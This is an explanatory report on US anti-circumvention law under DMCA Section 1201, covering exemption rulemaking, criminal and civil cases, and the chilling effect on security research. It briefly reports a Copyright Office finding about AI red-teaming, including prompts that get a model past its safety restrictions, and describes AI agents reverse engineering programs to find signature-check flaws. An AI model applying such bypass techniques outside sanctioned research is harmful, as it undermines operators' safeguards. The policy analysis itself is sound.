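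The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of such research. Film, music, game and news trade groups opposed the exemption, as did the licensing bodies for disc encryption and an association of app developers. Opponents raised safety concerns and argued that the petitioners had not identified the locks they needed to bypass or shown that Section 1201 was causing the harm.

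NTIA thought the research was fair use and supported an exemption modelled on the one for security. But it doubted that several of the obstacles researchers had described were technological measures. It noted that neither side in these proceedings has much reason to raise that question, because petitioners want the certainty of an exemption even if they don't need one, and copyright owners don't want to concede that the law is narrower than people fear. NTIA therefore asked the Register to rule on the question explicitly, and to grant the exemption if she found that the obstacles did fall under Section 1201. If she was unwilling to create a new exemption, NTIA asked her to read the security exemption to cover at least some of the work.

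The Register refused the exemption in October 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). She accepted that the research was valuable but found that Section 1201 was not what hindered it. Researchers mostly reach these models through accounts on a company's servers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, she concluded that two common techniques do not by themselves violate the section: writing prompts that get a model past its safety restrictions, and opening a new account after the company has closed the first. The research was hindered by the companies' control of their own platforms, and an exemption would not oblige them to let anyone in.

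The Center welcomed this reasoning, since a researcher who does not circumvent anything needs no exemption. HackerOne was less satisfied in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, because the ruling gave some clarity but not the full protection the researchers had wanted. The Register's view does not bind a court, and it helps least where a lock clearly exists. For instance, a researcher who has to decrypt a model stored on a device to test it for bias would have to argue that her work counts as security research.

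### Medical repair, in court and back at the Office

In 2021, the Librarian first allowed people to bypass locks to repair medical devices. Two manufacturers' associations, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance and AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress to overturn the exemption. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down unlawful or arbitrary federal agency rules.

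A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2023 because the Library is part of Congress and so is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. In June 2024 the D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that Congress had made rules under the copyright title subject to that Act whether or not the Library is an agency. The ruling did not resolve the dispute over repair, but it lets people who lose in the rulemaking ask a court to review the result.

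The manufacturers lost again in the trial court and appealed. On 1 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that using copyrighted programs and data to repair medical devices is fair use (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*), and the exemption stood.

Eight weeks later, the Office declined to renew the medical repair exemption through the shorter renewal process. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports 43 renewal petitions and says the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one. It now has to go through the full process in one of ten proposed classes, alongside proposals for new or wider exemptions. The current exemption remains in force until October 2027.

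According to Gayed, eight petitioners asked for renewal, including the repair company iFixit and several firms that service hospital equipment. AdvaMed and the manufacturer Philips opposed it, as did the film, music and game industries' associations. AdvaMed had also objected in the previous cycle, but too late for the Office to have to consider its comment. This time it filed sworn statements from device executives and argued that the software and manuals for servicing a machine are separate works from the software that runs it on patients, and that manufacturers lock, license and sell them separately. The Office found that this evidence might make the existing record unreliable.

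The Office's decision is consistent with the court's because the judges were reviewing an exemption based on an earlier record, while the Office was deciding whether new evidence called for another look. If manufacturers can show that hospitals already buy the servicing software separately, they can argue that a bypass costs them sales of a copyrighted product. That is a stronger copyright argument than one based on a wish to control repairs, but the September ruling makes it hard to deny that repair is generally a fair use. Trimedx, one of the petitioners, said locks had left it to choose between the manufacturer's "inflated" prices and a device that did not work.

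### Cost, expiry and repetition

An exemption that nobody asks to renew expires, even if people still rely on it. In 2024, this ended an exemption that let players with physical disabilities use alternatives to a keyboard and mouse in video games. NTIA objected that the lack of a request does not prove a lack of need, since the people affected may not know about the process or have the means to take part. It suggested that the Office contact likely users before letting an exemption expire.

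People seeking a new exemption face a heavier burden. They have to gather legal arguments and evidence, answer well-funded trade associations, and may have to appear at a hearing. At the 2024 hearings Ken Austin, who had petitioned without a lawyer, asked whether he could consult anyone at the Office to prepare better for the next round in three years. Anyone whose problem arises just after the petition deadline must wait for the next cycle. NTIA concluded that the process might "no longer be adequately tailored" to balance the interests of rightsholders and lawful users.

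Renewing an exemption now takes little effort, but the filings are still repetitive. To renew the exemption for film clips in electronic books, petitioners filed very similar statements in 2018 and 2021 that a Professor Buster was still working on her series. The Office eventually asked for an update on her progress or the names of other people who used the exemption.

The Office had reviewed the whole system in its 2017 study of Section 1201. It defended the basic design, in which Congress bans circumvention and the Librarian makes exceptions based on evidence. It opposed limiting the ban to circumvention that leads to infringement, and did not want to allow a general market in circumvention tools. It proposed the short renewal procedure, which required no new legislation, and introduced it in the next cycle.

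The study also asked Congress for changes that the Office could not make itself. It recommended widening the permanent exceptions for security testing, encryption research and protecting personal data, and adding new ones for the reading software that blind people use, for unlocking phones and for repairing software-controlled products, including when a lock has become obsolete. It also recommended that Congress consider letting the Librarian authorise others to help people who hold an exemption.

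These proposals answer part of the criticism. Permanent exceptions would end the three-yearly expiry and petitions for the most settled uses, and a rule on outside help would protect a repairer who bypasses a lock for a customer. Neither would let a company sell unlocking tools to the public. Phone unlocking, repair and reading software were all still on the list for renewal in 2026 because Congress has not acted on the new permanent exceptions. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office again suggested that permanent exemptions from Congress could meet some needs that its own process could not.

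## Who has been prosecuted or sued, and did it keep the locks closed?

The exemptions granted every three years protect people who open a lock themselves, but never people who supply the tools. Prosecutors have mostly pursued suppliers. The defendants in the four best-known American cases all sold something. One made $50 from selling a single console, and another belonged to a group that prosecutors blamed for $65 million in losses.

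| Defendant | What they sold | Charges | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElcomSoft, 2002 | A program that unlocked Adobe's electronic books | Four counts of designing and marketing the program, one of conspiracy | No intention to break the law | Acquitted on all counts |
| Matthew Crippen, 2010 | Modification of Xbox 360 consoles | Two counts | The judge excluded evidence of fair use | Charges dropped during the trial |
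| Jeffrey Reichert, appeal decided 2014 | A modified Wii console | One count of trafficking | He believed the modification was legal | Twelve months and a day in prison |
| Gary Bowser, 2022 | Devices for running pirated console games | Conspiracy and trafficking | Pleaded guilty, but said he was not the mastermind | 40 months in prison and $4.5 million in restitution |

### An arrest in Las Vegas

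In July 2001, federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer visiting Las Vegas for a technical conference. He had helped write the e-book program for his employer, the Russian company ElcomSoft. Orlowski (2002) reported that Adobe, facing a public backlash, urged prosecutors not to pursue the case. Prosecutors freed Sklyarov that December in a deal that, according to Publishers Weekly's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in E-Book Hack Case* (2002), required him to testify against ElcomSoft.

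The company went on trial in San Jose a year later on the five charges listed in Bowman (2002). The lawyers argued at length about the word "wilful". *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002) reports that the judge told jurors they could convict only if the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to violate the law. Offering a product that could violate copyright was not enough. The jury acquitted the company on 17 December 2002.

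Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the EFF, took the acquittal as a message to prosecutors who wanted to jail toolmakers. *ElcomSoft gets off* (2002) was less hopeful, since other companies had seen that a circumvention tool could lead to an arrest and an expensive trial even if the defendant won. ElcomSoft's behaviour fits the second view. Its president, Alex Katalov, told Porterfield (2002), in *Russian software firm found innocent in copyright violation trial*, that the company no longer sold the e-book program anywhere. It still made its other decryption programs, whose buyers included large corporations and the FBI.

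### Two men who modified consoles

Game consoles check that a disc or program is genuine before they run it. A modification chip, soldered to the console's circuit board, fools or bypasses the check. Altering the disc drive's firmware can do the same.

Prosecutors accused Crippen, a hotel parking manager, of altering Xbox drives at his home in Anaheim, California. Gizmodo's *Prosecutors Dismiss Xbox-Modding Case Mid-Trial* describes the case as the first American jury trial to apply the anti-circumvention law to consoles. An undercover agent for the games industry's trade association had filmed Crippen altering a drive for $60.

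The judge ruled before the trial that Section 1201 has no fair use exception, but he also asked prosecutors to prove that Crippen knew he was breaking the law. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *US government drops case against Xbox chip modder*, the prosecutor then told the court that Crippen had tested the console with a pirated game. The government had not presented this evidence properly and dropped the case in the interest of "fairness and justice". Andrew Huang, the engineer who later challenged Section 1201 in court, was due to testify for the defence. His account, Bunnie Studios' *USA v. Crippen*, says that the case ended after one witness and that double jeopardy prevents a second trial.

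Reichert fared worse on the same issue. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Reichert* (2014), he helped moderate an online forum about modifying consoles. In 2007 an undercover agent asked him for a modified Wii. Reichert bought a Wii, installed a chip that let it play both genuine and pirated games, and sold it to the agent.

The trial judge excluded testimony from a friend of Reichert's, who would have said that Reichert thought it was legal to modify hardware and illegal only to sell copied games. The jury saw a forum post in which Reichert had written, "We aren't technically supposed to do it", and heard an agent testify that Reichert had called the chips a "gray area". The jury convicted him. The sentencing range under the guidelines was 15 to 21 months, partly because of his technical skill, although he was largely self-taught. The judge said Reichert was "getting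 a tough deal" and gave him a sentence below that range.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence by two votes to one. It did not decide what "wilfully" means in the criminal provision, because both sides agreed that the government had to prove Reichert knew he was breaking the law. The court noted that the government had not argued that a seller acts wilfully if he merely knows the device is designed for illegal purposes, so prosecutors could try that argument in another case.

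If prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the law, what the defendant has written or been told is important evidence. Reichert's jokes on a forum helped convict him. A regulator could make such cases easier to prove by notifying every owner of oversight hardware in writing that bypassing it is illegal.

### The salesman and his absent colleagues

Bowser ran websites for Team Xecuter, a group of more than a dozen people around the world who developed, made and sold devices for the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. The Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* (2022) says some devices came preloaded with pirated games. When console makers announced new security features, the group released new devices to defeat them.

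The Dominican Republic deported Bowser, a Canadian, after his arrest in September 2020. He pleaded guilty a year later. According to TorrentFreak (2022), prosecutors asked for five years, partly to deter others from continuing the group's work, while his lawyers asked for 19 months, 16 of which he had already served. His lawyers said the people who earned the most had used him. Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes* reported that, besides the restitution, he agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million to settle a civil suit.

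The indictment also named Max Louarn, a French national, and Yuanning Chen, a Chinese national, but neither was in custody when the judge sentenced Bowser in February 2022. The United States had caught Bowser, who dealt with customers. The group's developers and suppliers could live in any country that would shelter them, whereas agents had been able to arrest Sklyarov because he came to Las Vegas.

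### How rare these cases are

The Department of Justice's *PRO IP Act Annual Report FY 2023* counts the intellectual property cases that federal prosecutors charged in the year to September 2023.

| Type of charge | Cases |
|---|---|
| Trafficking in counterfeit goods | 21 |
| Theft of trade secrets | 5 |
| Criminal copyright infringement | 1 |
| Section 1201 | 0 |

The count may omit cases in which prosecutors charged only a conspiracy, and a single year is weak evidence about the long run. But a low number is unsurprising, because a person who unlocks a device at home fits none of the priorities the Department of Justice lists: health and safety, trade secrets, and large-scale commercial counterfeiting and online piracy.

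A Section 1201 charge may be a small part of a case. In March 2023 a court sentenced Bill Omar Carrasquillo to five and a half years for reselling cable television to thousands of subscribers, a business that earned him and his co-defendants more than $30 million. Only one of his twelve counts was under the DMCA. The others included copyright infringement, wire fraud, money laundering and tax evasion.

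Prosecutors sometimes don't bring charges under the anti-circumvention law even when someone has removed a lock. In November 2022 they announced charges of copyright infringement, wire fraud and money laundering against two Russians accused of running Z-Library, a website that offered e-books stripped of their protection. In 2025 prosecutors accused Steven Hale, who had worked for a disc manufacturer in Memphis, of bypassing the encryption on stolen Blu-ray discs to copy the films. They charged him with copyright infringement and transporting stolen goods.

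One case suggests that wire fraud law can stand in for Section 1201 in protecting a lock that depends on keys. Brad Pearce worked for Avaya, which makes business telephone systems. He used his administrator's access to generate tens of thousands of genuine software licence keys and sold them to resellers and others. The licences in the whole scheme had a retail value of more than $88 million. In September 2023 he and his wife pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for a first offence under Section 1201. Courts disagree on whether using a genuine key counts as circumvention, and charging fraud let prosecutors avoid that question.

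### Civil suits

Most enforcement has been civil, though there has been less of it than the law's reputation suggests. In *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, Asay (2024) searched the legal database Westlaw for every opinion in which a court had applied Section 1201. His team found 209 between late 1998 and early 2022, about nine a year, and only 17 came from appeals courts. Nearly half of the 209 opinions concerned software, and only a couple concerned music, which had featured heavily in the debates before the law passed.

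Many defendants in civil suits were individuals who never answered the claim. A court can then rule for the plaintiff by default, and because the DMCA sets damages for each act or device, some of these default judgments ran into millions of dollars. Criminal defendants are typically commercial sellers, some of them very small.

Plaintiffs won most of the cases, even excluding default judgments, but outside the Ninth Circuit plaintiffs and defendants won about equally often. Asay attributes the difference to the Ninth Circuit's rule that bypassing a lock can be illegal even without copyright infringement. That is plausible, but California's courts may also attract different kinds of plaintiffs and disputes, and comparing win rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

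The study counts written opinions, so it misses suits that settled early and products that developers withdrew after a lawyer's letter. It may therefore miss the most effective enforcement. In February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a free program that let people play Switch games on a computer. Yuzu did not include the keys needed to decrypt the games, so users had to supply them. Nintendo argued that the program was still a circumvention tool because it used those keys to decrypt games without permission.

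The company settled about a week later, agreeing to pay $2.4 million and to stop developing and distributing Yuzu. Its developers also abandoned Citra, a similar program for an older Nintendo console. The potential damages for every copy gave a small team good reason to settle. As a result, no court decided whether a program that relies on the user's own keys violates Section 1201.

### What became of the tools

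The law stopped the sale of a commercial DVD copier, but free software can still unlock DVDs. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops, closed in August 2004, within months of losing in court. VLC, a free media player distributed by a French non-profit, can play encrypted discs without a licence. It includes a library, libdvdcss, that can work out a disc's keys, so changing the keys that the studios issue to manufacturers would not stop VLC.

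The ban still affects how people get this library. Several large distributors of the Linux operating system leave it out of their standard installation for legal reasons, so users who want to watch a DVD have to get it elsewhere. This takes a few minutes for someone who knows what to look for, but other users may conclude that the computer cannot play DVDs.

With e-books, unlocked copies became a bigger problem than the unlocking tool. ElcomSoft gave up its program in 2002, but when the United States seized Z-Library's domains in 2022, the site claimed to offer more than 11 million books, which readers could download without bypassing any locks. The seizure took about 249 web domains offline, which disrupted the distribution of copies but did not change how hard the locks were to break.

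Of the three, the Switch comes closest to a lock on what a machine does, since each owner has to modify her own console. The case against Team Xecuter removed a prominent seller, but Atmosphère, free software for modified Switches, survived, and its developers were not among the three people charged. Yuzu's code was public too, and after the settlement other programmers released versions of it under new names, though without the original team, its website or its income.

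In all three cases, enforcement worked better against organisations than against code. It could end a company or take away a project's funding, and new versions of a tool may arrive more slowly when its best developers have left. Such delays do more harm to a tool that needs constant updates than to one that defeats a lock the maker can no longer change. DVD players in people's homes still have to play old discs, so the DVD lock has stayed broken. Nintendo can change the hardware in each new console and make attackers start again.

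### The case for inconvenience

Rightsholders can accept all this and still think the law is worthwhile, even if it doesn't stop every expert, as long as ordinary customers find it easier to buy the product than to break the lock. Prosecutors at Bowser's sentencing quoted a victim's statement that made a similar point, that developers have fewer incentives to create games when circumvention devices become "readily available".

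The evidence from Reichert's trial shows how much inconvenience can matter. A government witness called chip installation a "pretty complicated process", because the installer had to find the right points on the board and could damage it by holding the soldering iron there too long. One modification needed 29 wires. Reichert warned that one chip was not for "normal people". Customers who could not solder therefore needed an installer, and undercover agents can easily find installers who advertise.

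The estimate of $65 million in losses, however, concerns a group that sold devices openly on websites two decades after Congress passed the ban. The figure is not enough to determine whether the law failed to keep the devices off the market or prevented much larger losses. It also doesn't measure how many people who played a pirated game would otherwise have bought it.

The law's effect is also hard to separate from other changes. In the years after the DMCA, streaming services made legal films and music more convenient, which reduced the reward for breaking a lock, and console makers improved their security. A good test of deterrence would compare how easily people could get the same tool before and after an enforcement action, or in countries with and without a ban on such tools. Asay's study cannot make this comparison because it relies on court opinions, and a firm that decides never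 to launch a product doesn't generate one.

The argument that the law works by making circumvention inconvenient is therefore strongest for mass-market products. ElcomSoft, 321 Studios and Yuzu's developers all stopped supplying tools that people had wanted, which is direct evidence that enforcement affects supply. The argument is weaker for a lock that must hold against a few determined owners. A studio loses little if one customer in a thousand unlocks a film for private use, but the one owner who breaks a regulator's lock on large-scale computation might control a data centre, and could afford to hire experts whom an ordinary customer cannot find.

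### When AI does the reverse engineering

The inconvenience of breaking a lock depends on skill being scarce, and AI is making one of the relevant skills easier to obtain. To break a lock, an attacker often has to understand a program without its source code, the readable text that its programmers wrote. The company distributes only the finished program, a long series of instructions for a processor. Hobbyists have long rebuilt the source code of old video games from such instructions, but a single game could take a team of volunteers years.

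By October 2026 they were doing this with AI, according to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, 2026). The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. AI had also written mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the rebuilt version against the original. An agent can see where its attempt differs and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result.

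Rebuilding a program's source code does not by itself break the program's lock. If the maker has encrypted the program, somebody has to decrypt it before rebuilding the source code. If a device accepts only firmware with the maker's digital signature, the source code does not reveal the secret key used to sign it, but it can reveal a mistake in the code that checks the signature. An agent looking for such a mistake can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the device either runs the unsigned program or refuses it.

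Easier reverse engineering would weaken the trafficking ban, which has been the most effective part of the law because most people depended on a supplier whom a rightsholder could sue. Someone who can ask an AI agent to write a bypass for her own device doesn't need a supplier like ElcomSoft. She would still violate the ban on circumvention if the lock controls access, but other people might not know. The AI company would be easy to identify and sue, but a general-purpose model is not "primarily designed" for circumvention and has many other commercial uses, so the company would probably be liable only if it marketed the model for circumvention.

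Physical locks would lose less of their protection, because an owner can use an AI model to find out where to attach 29 wires, but someone still has to solder them on every machine the owner wants to unlock.

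## What has the law done to security research?

Most of the people prosecuted under Section 1201 sold circumvention tools. Security researchers also bypass locks and tell others how, but they do it to find flaws. Few of them have been defendants, so court rulings show little about how the law affects their work. The evidence comes from well-documented incidents, an experiment on manufacturers, and surveys and interviews. An incident can show how a legal threat stops or delays research, but not how often this happens. Surveys give numbers, but people who have had legal trouble may be more likely to answer. The experiment shows how companies actually behave, but only when a researcher asks permission in advance.

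### Three incidents, 2000–2005

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of about 180 music, electronics and software companies, invited the public to attack six technologies for protecting music. Four of them were audio watermarks, sounds in a recording that a machine can detect but a listener can't hear. Anyone who succeeded could claim a share of $10,000 if they promised to keep the method secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, led a team that gave up the money in order to publish.

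The team concluded that attackers would quickly defeat the technologies. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Edward Felten*, Felten (2001) said the researchers left all computer code out of their paper before anyone objected, because they were worried about the DMCA and the DeCSS ruling. A workshop accepted the paper. Felten sent an advance copy to Verance, which made one of the watermarks, and Verance alerted SDMI.

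Nine days after Felten sent the copy, Matthew Oppenheim wrote to him, urging him to withdraw the paper (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). Oppenheim was a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America and secretary of SDMI's foundation. He argued that the contest's online terms did not permit publication, and that the team could therefore face "actions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act". He also sent the letter to Princeton officials and to the Navy laboratory that employed the workshop's programme chair.

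Verance then asked for 25 changes, which Felten thought would remove almost all the technical detail. The programme chair dropped the paper, but the full committee voted to restore it. The authors still withdrew it because they feared a lawsuit against themselves, the organisers and their employers. A few hours later, SDMI told the press that it had never intended to sue.

Felten's team sued in June 2001, asking a court to declare that they could publish. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation at another conference that August, and the researchers added two sections of code to the paper. The judge dismissed the case in November. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reports that the team did not appeal, partly because the government had told the court that "scientists attempting to study access control technologies" were not subject to the DMCA.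 That was a litigant's reading of the statute, so other researchers could not rely on it as they could on a ruling.

The letter delayed the presentation by less than four months, but Felten said his research had almost stopped in the meantime and that he had spent more time defending the paper than producing it. The delay did little to protect the watermarks, because someone had leaked a draft to a public website days before the authors withdrew the paper.

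Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, chose not to publish a flaw he had found in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting the video signal sent to a screen, although he had received no threat. With 50 HDCP displays and a few desktop computers, an attacker could work out the system's master key, decrypt any HDCP signal and build devices that passed as genuine. In the sworn *Declaration of Niels Ferguson* (2001), he said that the letter to Felten and the arrest of ElcomSoft's programmer Dmitry Sklyarov had deterred him from publishing. An American lawyer had told him that he could be liable even if he published in the Netherlands, and he feared arrest on his next visit to the United States. According to IT World Canada, he told reporters that Intel had been "very friendly".

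Ferguson's silence did not keep HDCP secure. Other cryptographers presented a similar attack that November at the workshop he had planned to attend, and in 2010 the master key appeared online.

The third incident put the public at risk. In 2005 Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs with copy protection called XCP, which installed a rootkit, a program that hides files from a computer's owner and its operating system. A virus could use the rootkit to hide as well. *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (Mulligan and Perzanowski, 2007) puts the number of affected users at up to two million.

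The public learned of the rootkit on 31 October, when the engineer Mark Russinovich described it on his blog. Felten and his colleague Alex Halderman had known of problems with XCP for almost a month. According to the exemption request quoted in Freedom to Tinker's *The DMCA Should Not Protect Spyware*, they had delayed publication to consult their own lawyers and their university's, and the delay left millions of consumers at risk for weeks longer than necessary.

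Fear of the DMCA explains only part of the delay. Researchers normally report a flaw to the maker first, and the security company F-Secure had contacted Sony BMG privately on 4 October. But Mulligan and Perzanowski, who had advised Felten and Halderman, found that Sony BMG took no discernible action until Russinovich published. Sony BMG announced a recall about two weeks later, so earlier publication would probably have protected customers sooner.

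All three accounts come at least partly from people who wanted to change the law or win an exemption from it. The surviving letter supports Felten's account, but the only evidence for why Ferguson stayed silent is his own statement.

### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher can reduce the legal risk by getting the manufacturer's consent. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) tested how easily researchers can get it.

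Gamero-Garrido and colleagues chose 75 companies that sold consumer electronics or software in the United States, from start-ups to some of the country's largest firms, and picked one popular product from each. They divided the companies at random, apart from a few later exclusions, among four established security researchers, who then asked for permission to test the products. Two of the researchers were academics, one senior and one junior, and two were independent, one American and one European.

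Each researcher first sent an email, usually to a technical manager. About half the emails mentioned Section 1201 and asked for permission to "potentially circumvent security mechanisms". If a company did not answer, all the researchers except the American independent followed up with a registered letter to its legal department. The study's organisers wrote the replies to any questions and ignored requests for phone calls so that every exchange stayed in writing.

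| Outcome | Companies |
|---|---|
| Granted permission without conditions | 2 |
| Granted permission with conditions | 13 |
| Refused | 5 |
| Replied but never gave a decision | 10 |
| Replied, but the study ended the exchange, mostly after the company asked for a call | 6 |
| Did not reply | 39 |

Only a fifth of the companies agreed. Most of those wanted advance warning of any findings, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. One of the five that refused said it was being asked to waive its rights under the DMCA.

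The academics received replies from 30 of the 38 companies they contacted, and the independent researchers from 6 of 37. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then compared how often companies granted permission, leaving out six exchanges the team had ended and 16 companies that might never have seen the request. Of the remaining companies, 13 of 33 granted permission to an academic and 2 of 20 to an independent researcher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Each group had only two people, so the study can't show whether companies were responding to a university's name or to something else about the individuals.

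Companies granted seven requests that mentioned Section 1201 and refused four. They granted eight that did not mention it and refused one. These differences were too small to be statistically significant. Companies that had published a policy for receiving reports of flaws seemed more willing to agree, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

The study shows that consent is hard to get, particularly for people without university backing. It doesn't show that the companies that didn't reply would have sued, since many businesses ignore unexpected emails. Recruiting researchers was also difficult, which may be just as revealing. Three agreed to take part and then withdrew, two because they feared retribution from companies they or their staff dealt with.

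The same team also surveyed researchers, inviting 1,369 people who had posted to security mailing lists. Of these, 110 (8 per cent) completed enough of the survey to count. To avoid leading respondents, the team listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a product, in random order. The other four were an unpopular product, missing data, too little computing power and too little time.

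More than 38 per cent of respondents agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a product. Respondents were one and a half times as likely to agree strongly with that reason as with the others (p = 0.034). But the share who strongly disagreed with it was also slightly higher than average, so legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

Forty-nine per cent of those surveyed had feared legal action over their research, and roughly a quarter of the whole group had changed or abandoned a project as a result. Twenty-two per cent had received a legal threat, but only two people, just under 2 per cent, had been defendants in court. One respondent reported having "sat on a vuln [security flaw] for a decade". Others published anonymously.

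### What researchers report now

The newest study, *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026), covers more than thirty years of legal trouble. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, as well as eight professionals who support researchers in such situations, for a total of 54 hours. Because they looked for people who had faced legal risk, the study can't show how common that risk is, but it gives a much fuller picture of what such people do.

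Some researchers abandoned projects or cancelled talks. Others found flaws and told nobody, which Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Three said they were offered "life-changing money" for their collections and their silence, in some cases by people they could not identify. For oversight hardware, a secret sale could be worse than publication, because a buyer who wanted to evade the rules could use the flaw while the regulator still trusted the chips.

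Contract law worried the researchers more than Section 1201 did. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) ranks areas of law by how often participants mentioned them. Contract came first by a wide margin, because many products' terms of service restrict testing or publication. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers, came second, and the DMCA, which includes Section 1201, came third. Defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud followed.

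*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists and found that legal threats were common but often failed to make people retract or change their work. The respondents had answered announcements on websites and social media. Fifty-two per cent of the researchers reported a legal threat, and 69 per cent of all respondents did so when the question also counted threats to their employers. Among people who had received a legal threat, 73 per cent consulted a lawyer and 63 per cent did not retract or change their work. Even so, 44 per cent of all respondents said that fear of threats from lawyers or criminals had affected their work.

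The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, found similar results in earlier interviews with twenty researchers. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that some went through intermediaries or withheld their findings from the public.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of Section 1201, and doing so would be difficult. A researcher who unlocks a smart speaker and tests the server it connects to may violate Section 1201, the computer fraud statute and the maker's terms of service. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) treats each as a separate source of risk. Fraud law can add another when researchers use false identities, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) discusses. Even if Congress repealed Section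 1201, many of the researchers in these surveys would still have reason to seek legal advice.

### Threats without lawsuits

The Business Software Alliance, the software companies' trade association, argued during the rulemaking that led to the 2015 research exemption that the exemption's supporters had shown little evidence of researchers declining to test products because of Section 1201, and that almost all software companies already had procedures for working with outside researchers. The exemption has since become much broader. Court records also seem to support the companies, since Asay found that judges almost never mention the statute's permanent exceptions, including those for research, in their opinions.

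However, the scarcity of judgments is weak evidence that researchers are safe, because most threats never reach a court. In the 2017 survey, about twelve times as many people had received a threat as had been sued. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, only 8 per cent of the people threatened reported a lawsuit. A company can send a letter for very little money, but the recipient may need a lawyer and lose months of work. Pisaniello and colleagues heard that threats were costly and disruptive even when the legal basis was doubtful and the company never followed through. Ferguson changed his plans although he had not received a letter.

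The experiment also contradicts the association's second claim. Most of the companies that clearly received a request had no published policy on reports of flaws, and only a minority gave permission.

However, most of the researchers who received a threat in Doe and Whittaker's survey stood by their work. One lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that companies often backed down as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. The danger is greatest for researchers who can't get a lawyer. Those at universities can't always count on legal help either, since several participants warned that a university's lawyers protect the university first.

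It is harder to tell whether the wider exemption has helped. Xiao and Sellars think the long-standing risks under the DMCA, computer fraud law and contract are now better understood and, in some respects, considerably reduced. But some people interviewed for the 2026 study said the exemption did not fully remove their worries. The exemption does not cover circumvention tools or breaches of contract. Nobody has compared the amount or quality of research before and after the exemption expanded, so the volume of lost work remains unknown.

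Makers also fear that researchers will publish a flaw before customers have a fix. This fear is most serious when the maker can't repair the product. Verance could not change the watermark on discs it had already helped to protect, and Intel could not easily replace the master key behind every HDCP screen. A software company can usually send out an update, so a short delay before publication does little harm and protects its customers. But researchers still want the right to publish eventually, because a company told privately about a flaw may do nothing, as Sony BMG's behaviour shows.

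AI is making the timing of disclosure harder to manage. Park and Thomas write in *Above the Parapets* that Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects with its Claude Mythos model, and that developers had repaired only 97 of them when the paper was written. Publishing such flaws immediately would expose many users, but keeping researchers quiet would not help for long, because attackers with similar models can find the same flaws.

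### Who promises not to sue or prosecute

Governments have responded mainly by changing computer misuse law. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The department took its definition of such research largely from the Section 1201 exemption. The definition does not cover looking for flaws in a system in order to extort its owner.

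The policy doesn't cover prosecutions under Section 1201, and the department can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or private companies from suing under the computer fraud statute. Pisaniello and colleagues found that researchers were unsure whether improvements based on such non-binding guidance would last.

Portugal has gone further by changing its cybercrime statute. A December 2025 decree added an article that exempts some acts from punishment because of the public interest in cybersecurity. The exemption covers unauthorised access and data interception, according to ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). Among other conditions, researchers must not seek economic advantage or violate protected personal data, must report what they find promptly, and must do no more than the test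 requires (Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*). The decree took effect on 3 April 2026 (ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026)).

The new article amends the cybercrime law, so it does not lift the separate ban on circumvention in Portugal's copyright code. A researcher would need some other exception to decrypt a device's firmware.

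*Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* lists Belgium, Malta and the Netherlands as the other EU members with legislation protecting such work. It also cites the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, whose non-binding preamble urges member states to address researchers' exposure to criminal liability.

Germany's justice ministry proposed a similar change in November 2024. Under its draft, unauthorised access, interception or data alteration would not be a crime if a researcher meant to find and report a flaw and her actions were necessary for that. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft did not become law before the election that followed. The British government committed in late 2025 to revising the Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which has no defence for public-interest research.

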